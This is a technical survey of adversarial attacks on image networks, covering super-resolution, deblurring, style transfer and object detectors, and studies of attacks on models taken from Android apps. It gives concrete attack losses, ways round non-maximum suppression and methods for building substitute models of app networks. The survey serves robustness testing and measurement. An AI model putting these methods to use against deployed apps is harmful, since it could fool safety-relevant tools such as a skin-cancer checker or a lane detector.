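Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, attacked LIIF, a network that can enlarge a picture by any factor. At eightfold enlargement, the output PSNR was 22.87 dB with the same step rule and 17.07 dB with steps that shrank from ε to ε/2, ε/3 and so on, while the input PSNR hardly changed. With every step kept at ε, the output PSNR was 25.22 dB, probably because the attack kept overshooting. The 2019 figures, including the one for CARN-M, are therefore best read as lower limits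 on the damage.

This attack was designed mainly to work at every enlargement factor, which matters for an app that lets the user choose the zoom. LIIF can compute a colour for any point in the picture. The attack samples a few points per input pixel and maximises the change in their colours, without producing the whole enlarged image at every step. It also increases the contrast between neighbouring points to help the perturbation transfer to other models. On the 100 photographs, LIIF's output PSNR stayed between 16.6 and 17.9 dB for enlargements from 2 to 30 times.

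The results for three networks at fourfold enlargement show why an output score needs the input score beside it:

| Network | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIIF | 38.36 dB | 16.62 dB | 12.2 |
| LTE | 38.49 dB | 17.14 dB | 11.7 |
| CiaoSR | 32.80 dB | 12.35 dB | 10.5 |

CiaoSR has the worst output but the lowest ratio. LIIF takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 on that scale lets each value change by at most 4 of 255 levels, and the input PSNR can't fall below 36.1 dB. CiaoSR's inputs changed by more than that, probably because it uses a scale from 0 to 1, so its output may be worst because the attack was larger. Its lower ratio doesn't prove that it is more stable, since outputs can't move beyond black or white and the ratio tends to fall as budgets grow.

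### Attacks on related restoration models

Networks that remove blur can fail even more completely. Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, attacked three such networks at about 8/255, using the true sharp image as the reference. The steps of 2.55 levels could reach the edge of the budget in four iterations. These are the PSNRs on 1,111 test photographs:

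| Network | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | CosPGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | CosPGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.41 | 11.36 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 7.85 | 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 10.27 | 8.67 | 5.95 | 5.81 |

A uniform mid-grey image has a PSNR of at least 6.0 dB against any photograph, with the minimum reached when every pixel is pure black or white. On average, NAFNet's attacked output was therefore further from the true picture than a uniform mid-grey image could be.

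CosPGD, the pixel-weighting attack from segmentation, made a difference only on NAFNet. After five steps, NAFNet appeared about as robust as the Baseline network under PGD but weaker under CosPGD. PGD needed 20 steps to reveal this weakness, as Agnihotri and colleagues note in the original CosPGD paper. A tester who can run 20 steps gains little from CosPGD here, whereas in segmentation CosPGD's better loss mattered even in long runs.

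The ranking also depended on the attack budget. Under five steps of CosPGD at about 2/255, NAFNet outperformed the Baseline network, 18.46 dB to 16.99 dB.

Adversarial training with FGSM raised Restormer's PSNR under a 20-step PGD attack to 21.58 dB but lowered its clean PSNR from 31.99 to 30.25 dB. Its PSNR under a ten-step attack was 23.50 dB, so it was still falling between ten and 20 steps. The other two networks stayed below 13 dB under attack after the same training.

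Dai and Jiang attacked models that use a second, high-resolution picture as a source of texture. They changed only the second picture, at ε = 8/255 for 50 iterations, so the attack does not apply to apps that enlarge a single photograph. PSNR against the true image fell from 27.76 to 17.12 dB for DATSR, but only from 25.40 to 21.84 dB for TTSR. Dai and Jiang attribute the smaller drop to TTSR's shrinking of the second picture, which filters out fine perturbations.

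Image compression by neural networks has the same weakness. *NIC-RobustBench*, a 2025 toolkit for testing these networks, measures image similarity before and after reconstruction, and both measurements are needed to calculate an amplification ratio. In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026), PGD at 16/255 reduced the PSNR of an undefended system to 9.90 dB. With the paper's defence, PSNR was about 25 dB under attacks adapted to that defence. Changing every pixel by the full 16/255 would by itself give a PSNR of 24.0 dB, so the defended system may have amplified the perturbation very little.

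Generative restorers start from random noise, so they can give different outputs for the same input. Hotegni and colleagues use the same noise for the clean and attacked inputs, so that ordinary variation doesn't count as damage. For models that gradually transform the degraded picture into a clean one, they also prove a limit on how much the model can amplify a small change to the input. If two nearby pictures separate at a rate of at most ρ times their current distance, that distance grows by a factor of at most e^ρ in one unit of time. For ρ = 2 the limit is about 7.4, though the actual growth may be much smaller.

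### What PSNR and SSIM miss

Choi's and Huang's teams both treat images with a PSNR above 30 dB as visually identical. That rule fails when the change is concentrated in a small area. If an attack alters a digit by changing 200 pixels of a 512×512 image by 100 levels each, the PSNR is still 39.3 dB. If the digit fills a 20×10 rectangle and SSIM uses 11×11 windows, only 600 windows touch it, about 0.2% of the total. Even if SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in all of them, the mean SSIM would still be 0.998.

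Choi's team produced such a change with a targeted attack, which moves the output towards a chosen picture x*:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − x*‖².

An attack at ε = 16/255 made ESRGAN turn the number 87 on a score card into 89, and all 20 people who looked at the enlarged picture read it as 89. In a second example, the attack made a man's open eyes look half closed, and 10 of the 20 viewers said the eyes were closed. These are two demonstrations, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

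PSNR and SSIM can also exaggerate harm. Brightening a whole picture by 20 levels gives a PSNR of 22.1 dB, although every detail remains readable. SSIM handles this case better, staying at about 0.99 in a window whose mean rises from 120 to 140. But SSIM is very sensitive to faint texture in smooth areas. If a patch of clear sky gains a pattern with a typical strength of 8 levels, SSIM with its usual constants falls to 0.48 there, while PSNR is 30.1 dB.

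PSNR and SSIM can rank attacks differently. In Dai and Jiang's experiment, two versions of TTSR lost almost the same PSNR (3.56 and 3.44 dB), but SSIM fell by 0.20 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Neither metric measures whether the invented texture looks plausible, which may matter more to the user than the size of the error.

### When a damaged picture does harm

If a holiday photograph is covered in fingerprint patterns after enlargement, the user can see that something went wrong and keep the original. A clean-looking picture showing the wrong number is more dangerous, even though its PSNR is much higher. The harm is greatest when someone enlarges a picture to read a sign, check a document or recognise a face.

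Recognition can fail after super-resolution whether or not the enlarged image looks damaged. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the enlarged characters are so badly deformed that text recognition could fail. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) describes super-resolution models trained to make a later classifier miss one chosen class, with little loss of image quality or of accuracy on the other classes. This attack requires tampering with the model instead of the input, but it still shows that a high image-quality score does not rule out a recognition failure.

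An app that enlarges pictures before recognising them should be tested end to end, because an attack on the upscaler alone may distort background texture that doesn't affect recognition. The tester can compute the gradient of the recogniser's loss back through the upscaler, use it to alter the input picture, and count how many predictions change.

Huang and colleagues suggest that picture agencies could add such perturbations to their low-resolution previews to stop people from upscaling them into usable copies. In Choi's experiment, resizing by one pixel had a large effect, which suggests that this protection would be easy to weaken.

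### Style transfer

Of the 100 app models that Wu and colleagues tested, eight were super-resolution models and 54 were style-transfer models, which redraw a photograph as a painting or a cartoon. The team scored both kinds by 1 − SSIM between the clean and attacked outputs and applied the same failure threshold.

The same attack applies unchanged to style-transfer models because they also turn an image into an image. PGD can again start from a random point and maximise the distance from the clean output. There is usually no true stylised picture to compare with, so the clean output is the only practical reference.

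The bicubic baseline doesn't suit style-transfer models, and the score means something different for them. Bicubic upscaling shows what a faithful enlargement does to a perturbation, but a style-transfer model is supposed to replace texture and may amplify small details by design. A better baseline is how much the output changes when the tester adds random noise of the same size as the perturbation or saves the photograph again as a JPEG.

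A low SSIM can also be harmless here. Suppose the model adds stripes eight pixels apart with a typical strength of 30 levels, and the attack shifts them by two pixels. The clean and attacked stripes are then uncorrelated, so SSIM falls to about 0.03 and the damage score is 0.97, yet the user sees the same style with the brushstrokes in slightly different places. Telling this apart from a real failure, such as a face that blends into the background, requires a human viewer or a check that the main objects are still recognisable.

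## Object detection

An object detector returns a list of labeled boxes, so an attack can remove boxes, add false ones, change their labels or move them. To measure the damage, the tester has to match the boxes from before and after the attack. Different matching rules can give very different failure rates for the same outputs.

### From candidate boxes to detections

Phones mostly use one-stage detectors, which predict all their boxes in a single pass. Janapa Reddi and colleagues list SSD-MobileNet v2 as the reference detector in the first version of MLPerf Mobile. It has 17 million parameters and a clean mAP of 0.244. The smallest YOLO models have far fewer parameters. *Performance Analysis of YOLOv11 and YOLOv8 for Mixed Traffic Object Detection* (2026) gives 3.01 million for YOLOv8n and 2.58 million for YOLOv11n.

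The older YOLOv3 is a useful example because much of the attack research used it. It divides a 416×416 picture into grids of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells, and each cell proposes three boxes, for a total of 10,647 candidates. Every candidate has four coordinates (two for the centre, plus width and height), an object score C for the probability that the box contains anything, and a probability for each class. The detector turns these candidates into a short list in three steps:

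1. It multiplies C by the highest class probability to get the candidate's confidence.
2. It discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold.
3. It keeps the most confident remaining box, removes others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. This step is called non-maximum suppression (NMS).

Suppose three candidate boxes surround the same dog, with confidences of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.60. All three pass a threshold of 0.5, but non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps only the one at 0.72.

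Other designs differ slightly. SSD has no separate object score and instead includes "background" among its classes, while YOLOv8 uses class scores alone.

### Where the gradients stop

| Part of the detector | Passes useful gradients? | What the attack optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Object and class scores | Yes | The scores themselves |
| Box coordinates | Yes | The coordinates themselves |
| Confidence threshold | No | Scores of all candidates before the threshold |
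| NMS | Not through the choice of boxes | All candidates around an object |

The confidence threshold is a step function. Lowering the confidence of a dog detection from 0.72 to 0.60 leaves its box in the output, so the box's presence doesn't show whether the attack is making progress. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) has a similar effect because the choice of which box survives changes abruptly, although a surviving box's score and coordinates still vary smoothly with the pixels.

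An attack meant to hide an object can fail if it lowers only the score of the box that survives non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that keeps the highest-scoring candidate and removes others that overlap it heavily. Suppose a detector produces three overlapping candidates for a dog, with the highest scored 0.72 and another scored 0.68. If the attack pushes the 0.72 candidate down to 0.1, NMS no longer removes the one at 0.68, and the detector still reports the dog. The attack has to lower all three scores, so attackers compute the loss on the candidates before NMS and use the full detector only to check the result.

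TensorFlow Lite's usual export for SSD models packs the score threshold and non-maximum suppression into one custom operator, which is hard to convert. A tester rebuilding a model taken from an app can end the network just before that operator and still get the gradients a white-box attack needs.

### Four goals and their losses

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built several attacks from the loss used to train YOLOv3:

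L = L_obj + λ₁L_noobj + λ₂L_box + L_class.

L_obj sums −ln C over the candidates responsible for a real object, and L_noobj sums −ln(1 − C) over the others. L_box is the squared error of the coordinates, L_class is the cross-entropy of the labels, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Training compares the candidates with a list of true objects. TOG replaces that list with one that suits the attacker.

To make objects vanish, the attack uses an empty list. Every candidate then counts as background, and apart from the constant weight the loss reduces to

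Σ −ln(1 − Cᵢ),

which the attack lowers. The derivative of each term with respect to the candidate's logit is C, so a candidate at 0.9 has nine times the weight of one at 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on objects that the detector still sees. Plain PGD on a segmentation model does the reverse and concentrates on pixels that are already wrong.

The original version of TOG invents objects by treating the current detections as correct and raising the whole loss. This increases the object scores of background candidates but also disturbs the real detections. The team's follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), instead raises the sum used for vanishing. The weighting in this sum hinders the attack, because a real object at 0.99 has 99 times the weight of a background candidate at 0.01, even though the real object's score has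 almost no room to rise.

To change labels, the attack keeps the boxes on the list but replaces each label with a chosen wrong one, then lowers the loss. Chow and colleagues used either the most likely wrong class or the least likely one.

The follow-up also describes RAP, an earlier attack that shifts boxes. It lowers

Σ [ln Cⱼ + ‖bⱼ − τ‖²],

where bⱼ holds the predicted box offsets and τ holds large false ones. Lowering ln C hides the object, while lowering the squared distance drags its box away. RAP attacks the part of a two-stage detector that proposes regions, which one-stage detectors lack, but a tester could apply the same squared distance to a one-stage detector's candidates. The boxes need not move far. If a box 100 pixels wide slides sideways by 34 pixels, its overlap with the original is 66/134, or 0.49, and it fails the common threshold of 0.5.

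### The dense attack of 2017

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), picks a random wrong class for each proposal and lowers

Σ (logit of the correct class − logit of the wrong class).

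The sum covers only proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, the same principle as the masked loss for segmentation.

The attack originally failed on some images because altering them led the detector to propose new regions, which it could still classify correctly. Xie's team therefore raised the overlap at which non-maximum suppression removes a proposal from 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000, so most boxes the detector might later propose were within a few pixels of one already under attack.

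DAG has no fixed perturbation budget. Each iteration changes any pixel value by at most 0.5 levels, and the attack runs for at most 150 iterations. A value could therefore change by up to 75 levels, but in the paper's illustrated example every change was under 10. The attack reduced one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.14% to 5.92% mAP and another from 72.07% to 3.36%. In a control test that shuffled each perturbation before adding it to the image, the first detector kept 68.68% mAP, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes rather than their size.

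### TOG on a MobileNet detector

TOG works on one-stage detectors, including a YOLOv3 with a MobileNetV1 backbone. Chow and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), ten iterations and steps of 0.008, starting from the original image. The attack could reach the edge of the budget in four steps. These are the mAP scores in percent on the full test sets:

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Invention | Most likely wrong label | Least likely wrong label |
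|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV1, VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53, VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53, COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

The compact backbone gave no protection, but it was hardly worse than the larger Darknet53. The two SSD models, which use the large VGG16 backbone, kept a little more mAP under the vanishing attack. Ten iterations from a single starting point are too few to show that the SSD models are more robust.

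Chow and colleagues also computed a single perturbation meant to work on every picture. It reduced the MobileNet detector's mAP to 20.44%. Training it took eight hours, but adding it to a new picture takes about a millisecond. They call this a black-box attack because it needs no model access when used, although they trained the perturbation on the detector under attack.

The follow-up measured how well attacks transfer between detectors. An untargeted attack computed on the MobileNet detector itself reduced its mAP from 71.84% to 0.43%. Adversarial images computed on the Darknet53 version reduced the MobileNet detector's mAP only to 60.13%, while those computed on SSD300 reduced it to 42.85%. The Darknet53 version was therefore the poorer substitute for computing attacks, even though it shares the MobileNet detector's overall design. None of these attacks used the methods that improved transfer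 between segmentation models, such as momentum.

Resizing also weakened the attack. The MobileNet detector scored 33.41% mAP on adversarial images computed for 416×416 inputs and then shrunk to 352×352, and 15.62% when the images were enlarged to 448×448 instead. An attacker who accounts for the app's resizing can avoid much of this loss in effectiveness.

### DetecBench and recent small detectors

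DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, covers 61 detectors, nearly all of them trained on COCO. It uses FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD at 8/255. The two iterative attacks take 20 steps of 0.01, and a detector's reliability score is the lower of its mAP scores under those two attacks.

Detectors with higher clean mAP generally also scored higher under FGSM, a weak attack. For the stronger iterative attacks, the paper finds at most a weak link between clean mAP and mAP under attack. Backbone size had a moderate effect. CenterNet with a small ResNet18 backbone did consistently poorly, while several detectors with large backbones did notably well. Backbone design also mattered, since TOOD was relatively reliable with a Swin transformer but among the least reliable detectors with a ConvNeXt.

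The ranking is somewhat uncertain. The paper lists MM Grounding DINO among the detectors that did well under attack, but later states that the team lacked the computing resources to attack it. The attacks also raise each detector's ordinary training loss rather than aiming for a specific result, such as making objects vanish. Their effect levelled off after about ten iterations, but a different loss might still do more damage. The ordinary loss isn't always weak, though, since untargeted TOG also uses it and reduced the MobileNet detector to 0.43%.

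DetecBench doesn't include SSD-MobileNet or a small YOLO model. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) compared sizes of YOLOv8 by how much an attack had to distort the image. Attacks on the smallest version, YOLOv8n, needed the least distortion, and attacks on the largest, YOLOv8x, needed the most.

The comparison used a confidence threshold of 0.75, and attacks needed more distortion when the threshold was lower. Part of YOLOv8n's weakness may therefore come from lower confidence scores. If a small model detects a dog with a confidence of 0.80 and a large one with 0.95, an attack has to lower the small model's score by only 0.05 to remove the dog from its detections. Testing each model at the threshold its app uses would show whether the difference matters to users.

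### Matching boxes before and after the attack

Suppose a detector correctly finds a person, a dog, a bicycle and a chair. An attack deletes the person and the dog, relabels the bicycle as a motorbike and leaves the chair alone. One tester matches the remaining boxes to the original ones by position and compares their labels. One of the two pairs has a new label, so the failure rate is 1 in 2. Another tester checks all four original objects and also counts the two deletions as failures, so the rate is 3 in 4.

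Now let the attack also invent ten boxes in empty parts of the picture:

| Count | Before the invented boxes | After ten invented boxes |
|---|---|---|
| New labels among surviving pairs | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Original objects deleted or relabelled | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| False boxes in the picture | 1 | 11 |

Neither failure rate changes, although the list now has 11 false boxes and one correct one. The relabelled bicycle counts as false because the picture contains no motorbike.

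Counting only surviving pairs can also make a detector look robust when it misses every object. If the attack makes it miss all four objects, no pairs remain and the rate is 0/0. Recording this as zero would imply that the attack had no effect. Wu and colleagues' failure threshold for app detectors also depends on box labels, so their result needs the same check.

The result also depends on how much overlap counts as a match. Suppose the bicycle's box is 100 pixels wide and the attack also moves it sideways by 20 pixels. Its overlap with the original is then 80/120, or 0.67. A tester who requires 0.5 keeps the pair and gets 1 failure in 2, while one who requires 0.75 drops it and gets 0 failures in 1, because only the unchanged chair is left. The count over all four original objects is 3 at either threshold, because the bicycle counts as missing instead of relabelled under the stricter one.

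Chow and colleagues define a separate success rate for each goal in their follow-up:

- For vanishing, they count the original boxes that no box of any class overlaps sufficiently after the attack. The example scores 2/4, but an invented box on top of the deleted dog would make the dog count as still present.
- For invention, they count the pictures that contain more boxes than before. Deleting two objects and inventing two others leaves the total at four, so the attack would not count as a success. Inventing three or three hundred would count equally.
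- For mislabelling, they count the original boxes that stay in place and take the chosen wrong label. With the least likely class as the target, this rate was below 80%, although almost 100% of boxes got some wrong label.

An attack can also have unintended effects. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) used visible patches to change the labels that YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 models gave to traffic lights. On two of its three datasets, the patches also made the detectors miss some objects and detect lights that did not exist. A count of changed labels would not include these errors.

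The tester must also choose whether to measure missed objects against the detector's clean output or against the true objects. In the traffic study mentioned above, *Performance Analysis of YOLOv11 and YOLOv8 for Mixed Traffic Object Detection*, YOLOv8n had a recall of 0.402 in bad weather, so it missed about 60 of every 100 objects without any attack. If an attack removed 30 of the 40 it found, the vanishing rate, which measures the attack's effect, would be 75%. The share of all objects missed, which measures how much of the scene the user loses, would rise from 60% to 90%.

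### What mAP adds and what it hides

mAP takes account of missed objects, wrong labels and false boxes together. It also covers a range of confidence cut-offs, so researchers can compare detectors without choosing one. But it doesn't show what went wrong. TOG reduced the MobileNet detector to between 0.45% and 3.75% whether the attack emptied the list, filled it with false boxes or changed the labels.

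mAP also depends on the order of the confidence scores more than on their values. Take a test with one class and four true objects, all found, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average precision is 1. Three attacks change the output in different ways:

| Change | Average precision | What an app with a threshold of 0.5 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ten false boxes at 0.55 | 1 | Four correct boxes and ten false ones |
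| Ten false boxes at 0.95 | 0.29 | Four correct boxes and ten false ones |
| All four confidences halved | 1 | Nothing |

In the first case, the detector reaches full recall before any false box enters the ranking. In the second, the ten false boxes rank highest, so precision is never better than 4/14. Halving the confidences doesn't change their order, so average precision stays perfect as long as the evaluation includes low-scoring boxes, even though the app's user sees no objects.

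Mean average precision (mAP) weights all classes equally, so it may not show how many objects an attack affects. If a test set contains only 1,000 people and 10 hairdryers, an attack that deletes every hairdryer lowers a perfect mAP from 1.0 to 0.5 while removing about 1% of the objects. Deleting every person produces the same mAP but removes about 99% of them.

The size of the drop also depends on the overlap threshold. If an attack shifts every box in a perfect set of detections sideways by a tenth of its width, each box's overlap with the true box (intersection over union) falls to 0.82. mAP at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 1, but COCO's average over ten thresholds falls to 0.7. TOG's scores on VOC, where the usual threshold is 0.5, therefore can't be compared directly with MLPerf's COCO scores.

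DetecBench mainly reports mAP because mAP correlates strongly with separate scores for small, medium and large objects. DetecBench tested this correlation on clean images and on images with simulated fog or low light, but not on images under attack. The separate scores are also versions of mAP, so they too depend on how detections are ranked by confidence.

For a particular app, two simpler numbers at its own confidence threshold are often more useful:

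missed-object rate = true objects without a correct box / all true objects,

false boxes per image = boxes without a matching true object / number of images.

Here a predicted box matches an object only if it has the right class and overlaps the object enough, and each object can match only one box. Testers need to measure both missed objects and false boxes, because a detector that returns nothing produces no false boxes, and one that covers the picture with boxes of every class may miss very few objects.

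Whether missed objects or false boxes matter more depends on what the app does with its detections. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) describes Obs-tackle, a system that runs a modified YOLOv3-tiny on an ordinary phone and warns blind users about obstacles in their path. Its reported recall in daylight is 92.6%, so it misses about 7 in 100 obstacles even without an attack. For such an app, the missed-object rate under a vanishing attack matters most, but false boxes could also make the warnings useless. In a photo search app, false boxes may matter more, because they can fill the results with irrelevant pictures, while a missed object leaves out only one. If the developer hasn't fixed the detection threshold, the tester can plot the missed-object rate against false boxes per image over a range of thresholds, with one curve for clean pictures and one for attacked pictures.

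## Failure rates reported for models in real apps

Research models with standard training fail almost completely when PGD attacks them directly at 8/255. Failure rates vary from 23% to 100% across studies of models taken from real apps and phones, largely because the teams counted different things. The most detailed of these studies reported 56 failures in 100 models.

### Which 100 models

In June 2021, Wu and colleagues downloaded about 5,000 of the most popular apps from each of five Android markets. Removing duplicates left about 15,000 apps, of which 3,064 contained neural networks. Many apps shared the same network, so the team's 3,845 model files contained only 800 distinct models.

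The 100 models in the robustness test came from the 251 in TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite format. More than half of the 800 collected models used commercial toolkits instead, mostly from ByteDance and SenseTime. About 80% of the models from those two companies detect face and body features, so the test left out roughly 250 such models, nearly a third of the total.

Wu's team scored the 100 models in four groups:

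| What the score counts | Tasks and number of models | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | Classification 11, text recognition 3, face comparison 1 | 15 |
| Changed box classes | Object detection 11, text detection 3 | 14 |
| Changed pixel labels | Segmentation 7, depth 1, pose 1 | 9 |
| Lost structural similarity | Style transfer 54, super-resolution 8 | 62 |

### Four damage scores and one threshold

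In the formulas below, a prime marks a value after the attack, and 1[·] again counts the cases that meet the condition in brackets:

D₁ = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ y′ᵢ]

D₂ = (1/n) Σ 1[c(bᵢ) ≠ c(b′ᵢ)]

D₃ = (1/MN) Σ 1[sᵢⱼ ≠ s′ᵢⱼ]

D₄ = 1 − SSIM(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here y is the label of one of N pictures, c(b) is the class of one of n boxes, s is the label of a pixel in an M×N picture, and f(x) is the output picture. A model fails if its score is above 0.6.

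The scores fit some of the tasks poorly. A text detector usually has only one class, "text", so the class of a box that remains after an attack can't change. Such a model can fail on D₂ only if missing boxes count as changed, which is unclear from the formula. A text-recognition model returns a string, and it is also unclear whether one wrong character makes the whole string a different label. An attack that changes each character independently with a probability of 5% alters about 64% of 20-character strings.

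Depth and pose models have no pixel labels. A depth model gives each pixel a distance, and almost any perturbation changes that distance slightly, for example from 2.000 to 2.001 metres. Comparing the values exactly would put D₃ near 1 for a harmless change, so the test needs a tolerance, which Wu's team doesn't give.

D₃ and D₄ also apply to a single picture, although each model had 20. Suppose an attack lowers SSIM by 0.9 on ten pictures and by 0.2 on the other ten. The average drop is 0.55, so the model passes even though the attack ruined half of its outputs. The model would fail if the tester used the worst picture instead of the average.

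### 56 failures, then 78

Wu's team attacked every model with PGD, using squared error as the loss for all ten tasks. The pictures came from public datasets such as COCO, VOC and CelebA or from an image search. With ε = 8 and 10 iterations, 56 models failed. Raising ε to 16 increased the number to 78.

Doubling the iterations to 20 raised the count by "about 14.2%", which fits an increase from 56 to 64 models. Those 8 extra models are more than a third of the 22 added with the larger budget, although the researchers call the count stable.

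The totals mostly reflect models that turn one picture into another, because these make up 62 of the 100. They also leave the results for the other 38 very uncertain:

| Budget | Most image-to-image failures possible | Fewest image-to-image failures possible |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8 | 56 of 62, and 0 of the other 38 | 18 of 62, and all of the other 38 |
| ε = 16 | 62 of 62, and 16 of the other 38 | 40 of 62, and all of the other 38 |

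The total of 56 is therefore consistent with all of the classifiers, detectors and segmentation models failing, or none of them. Laboratory results make it unlikely that none failed. But D₂ may miss deleted objects, and under D₃ a segmentation model still passes when the attack erases a small person, so some models that were badly affected may have passed.

The style-transfer results are hard to interpret because SSIM can fall sharply when brushstrokes merely move. A control with random noise of the same size would have shown how many of the 100 models pass the threshold without a carefully aimed attack, but Wu's team reports none.

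In a physical attack on an app that recognises receipts, a background of crossed dotted lines, chosen with the help of gradients, lowered the app's confidence from 0.99 to 0.096, while a random background left it at 0.99. In another app, a strip of paper tape on the road made the lane detector miss a lane or report the wrong type. These are individual examples, so they don't help estimate how many app models fail.

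### Missing attack settings

Wu and colleagues don't give the step size, the pixel scale or the starting point. The budgets of 8 and 16 are presumably pixel levels out of 255. The steps follow the sign of the gradient, as in an L∞ attack, but the paper describes the permitted region as a hypersphere, which suggests L2.

The starting point matters most for the 62 image-to-image models. If PGD starts at the original picture and measures squared error from the clean output, the gradient is zero and the attack can't change the picture. At least 18 of these models failed, so the team must have used a random start or a different reference picture.

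The missing step size also makes the effect of the extra iterations unclear. The 8 extra failures may come from a better search or, if ten steps were too short to use the full budget, from larger changes to the pictures. The jump to 78 failures at ε = 16 makes a short fixed step less likely, because ten such steps could hardly use the additional budget. But the team may have set the step as a fraction of ε, in which case it would have doubled too and could still have been too short.

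Squared error may also have weakened the attack on segmentation models. In a two-class model that outputs probabilities, each pixel's contribution to the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. A pixel that is already misclassified, with p = 0.1, contributes nine times as much as a correctly classified one with p = 0.9, the same ratio as in ordinary PGD with cross-entropy.

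### How much 20 pictures can tell

A classifier fails when at least 13 of its 20 pictures change label. If p is the share that would change in a very large test, the standard error of a test with n pictures is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 0.6 and n = 20 this is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Models near the threshold can therefore pass or fail by chance:

| Share of labels that change in a very large test | Chance of failing with 20 pictures |
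|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 70% | 77% |

A classifier that changes its answer on 70% of pictures would pass nearly a quarter of the time. Detectors produce more than 20 boxes, but boxes in the same picture tend to fail together, so the extra boxes add less information than the same number of independent boxes would.

If the 100 models were a random sample from a much larger population, the 56% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. But Wu's team doesn't say they chose the models randomly. An app may also contain a separate network for each painting style, all with the same design. If many of the 54 style-transfer models came from such sets, the sample contains far fewer than 100 independent cases.

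### Ten successful attacks with a 23% success rate

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, report successful attacks on all ten Android models they tested, but the average success rate was only 23%. A model counted as successfully attacked even if most of the attacks on it failed.

The team collected 62,822 apps from Google Play and extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models. They set aside 182 identical models that belonged to Google's Mobile Vision framework. Among the remaining 85 models, 43 closely resembled networks on TensorFlow Hub, and the team chose ten that developers had fine-tuned from MobileNets.

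They then ran 11 kinds of attack on the public MobileNets and tried the resulting images on the app models, with ten images per model. An attack succeeded on an image if the app model misclassified it and two researchers couldn't see that it had been altered, so the success rate depends partly on what the researchers noticed.

Average attack success rates ranged from 8% for Boundary Attack to 40% for an attack the paper calls Inversion. L∞ PGD succeeded 28% of the time with a budget of 0.05, which is about 13 out of 255 if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The average success rate across all attacks ranged from 4% to 57%, depending on the model.

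For comparison, the team computed attacks on randomly chosen public models. These "blind" attacks succeeded 7% of the time, but that rate may overstate their effect. All 11 blind attacks fooled a Pokémon classifier on 2 of its 10 images, and ten of the 11 fooled a skin-cancer classifier on 3. Three of the attacks computed on the matching public model gave the same numbers. The most likely explanation is that the two classifiers got those images wrong without any attack.

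Such errors would also inflate the paper's main comparison. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between a model's similarity to its public original and the attack success rate. The Pokémon and skin-cancer classifiers were the most similar to their originals. Subtracting each model's blind success rate lowers the correlation to 0.76. Similarity still appears to help the attacker, but ten models are too few to measure the effect precisely.

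### What "38 of 53 apps" leaves out

In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) built a closer substitute for the app's model. They compared the app model's weights with those of its public original to find which layers the developer had retrained. Then they retrained the same layers of the public model to separate one chosen class from another, and computed adversarial images on this two-class substitute.

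In a laboratory test on a flower classifier based on MobileNetV2, adversarial images computed on the public model fooled the classifier 14% of the time, and those computed on the two-class substitute fooled it 36% of the time. The success rate rose to 44% when the substitute's second class was the one the classifier most often confused with the first. Each rate came from 50 images of a single kind of flower.

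The number of real apps in the denominator shrank at each stage of the study:

| Apps | Number | 38 successful attacks as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Containing TensorFlow Lite models | 394 | 10% |
| Left after excluding apps with only Google's standard models | 114 | 33% |
| With models fine-tuned from a public network | 53 | 72% |

The paper reports the last of these shares. The 15 apps in which the attack failed are not necessarily robust, because some had no file of class names and others performed tasks for which the team couldn't find enough training images. The paper also doesn't report how many images the attack had to work on before an app counted as a success.

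Huang and Chen give exact rates for three apps. The attack fooled a skin-cancer app on 47 of 50 pictures of melanoma, a traffic-sign app on 38 of 50 stop signs, and a banknote reader on 28 of 50 notes worth 500 rupees. The standard error for the banknote reader is 7 percentage points. Each rate covers one selected class, so it may not represent the app's other classes.

The danger in the skin-cancer example comes partly from the app's own code. After the attack, the model's top answer was "not recognised", with a score of 0.66, but the app displayed this as "You have healthy skin". If the app had asked for another photograph instead, the same model error would have been much less dangerous.

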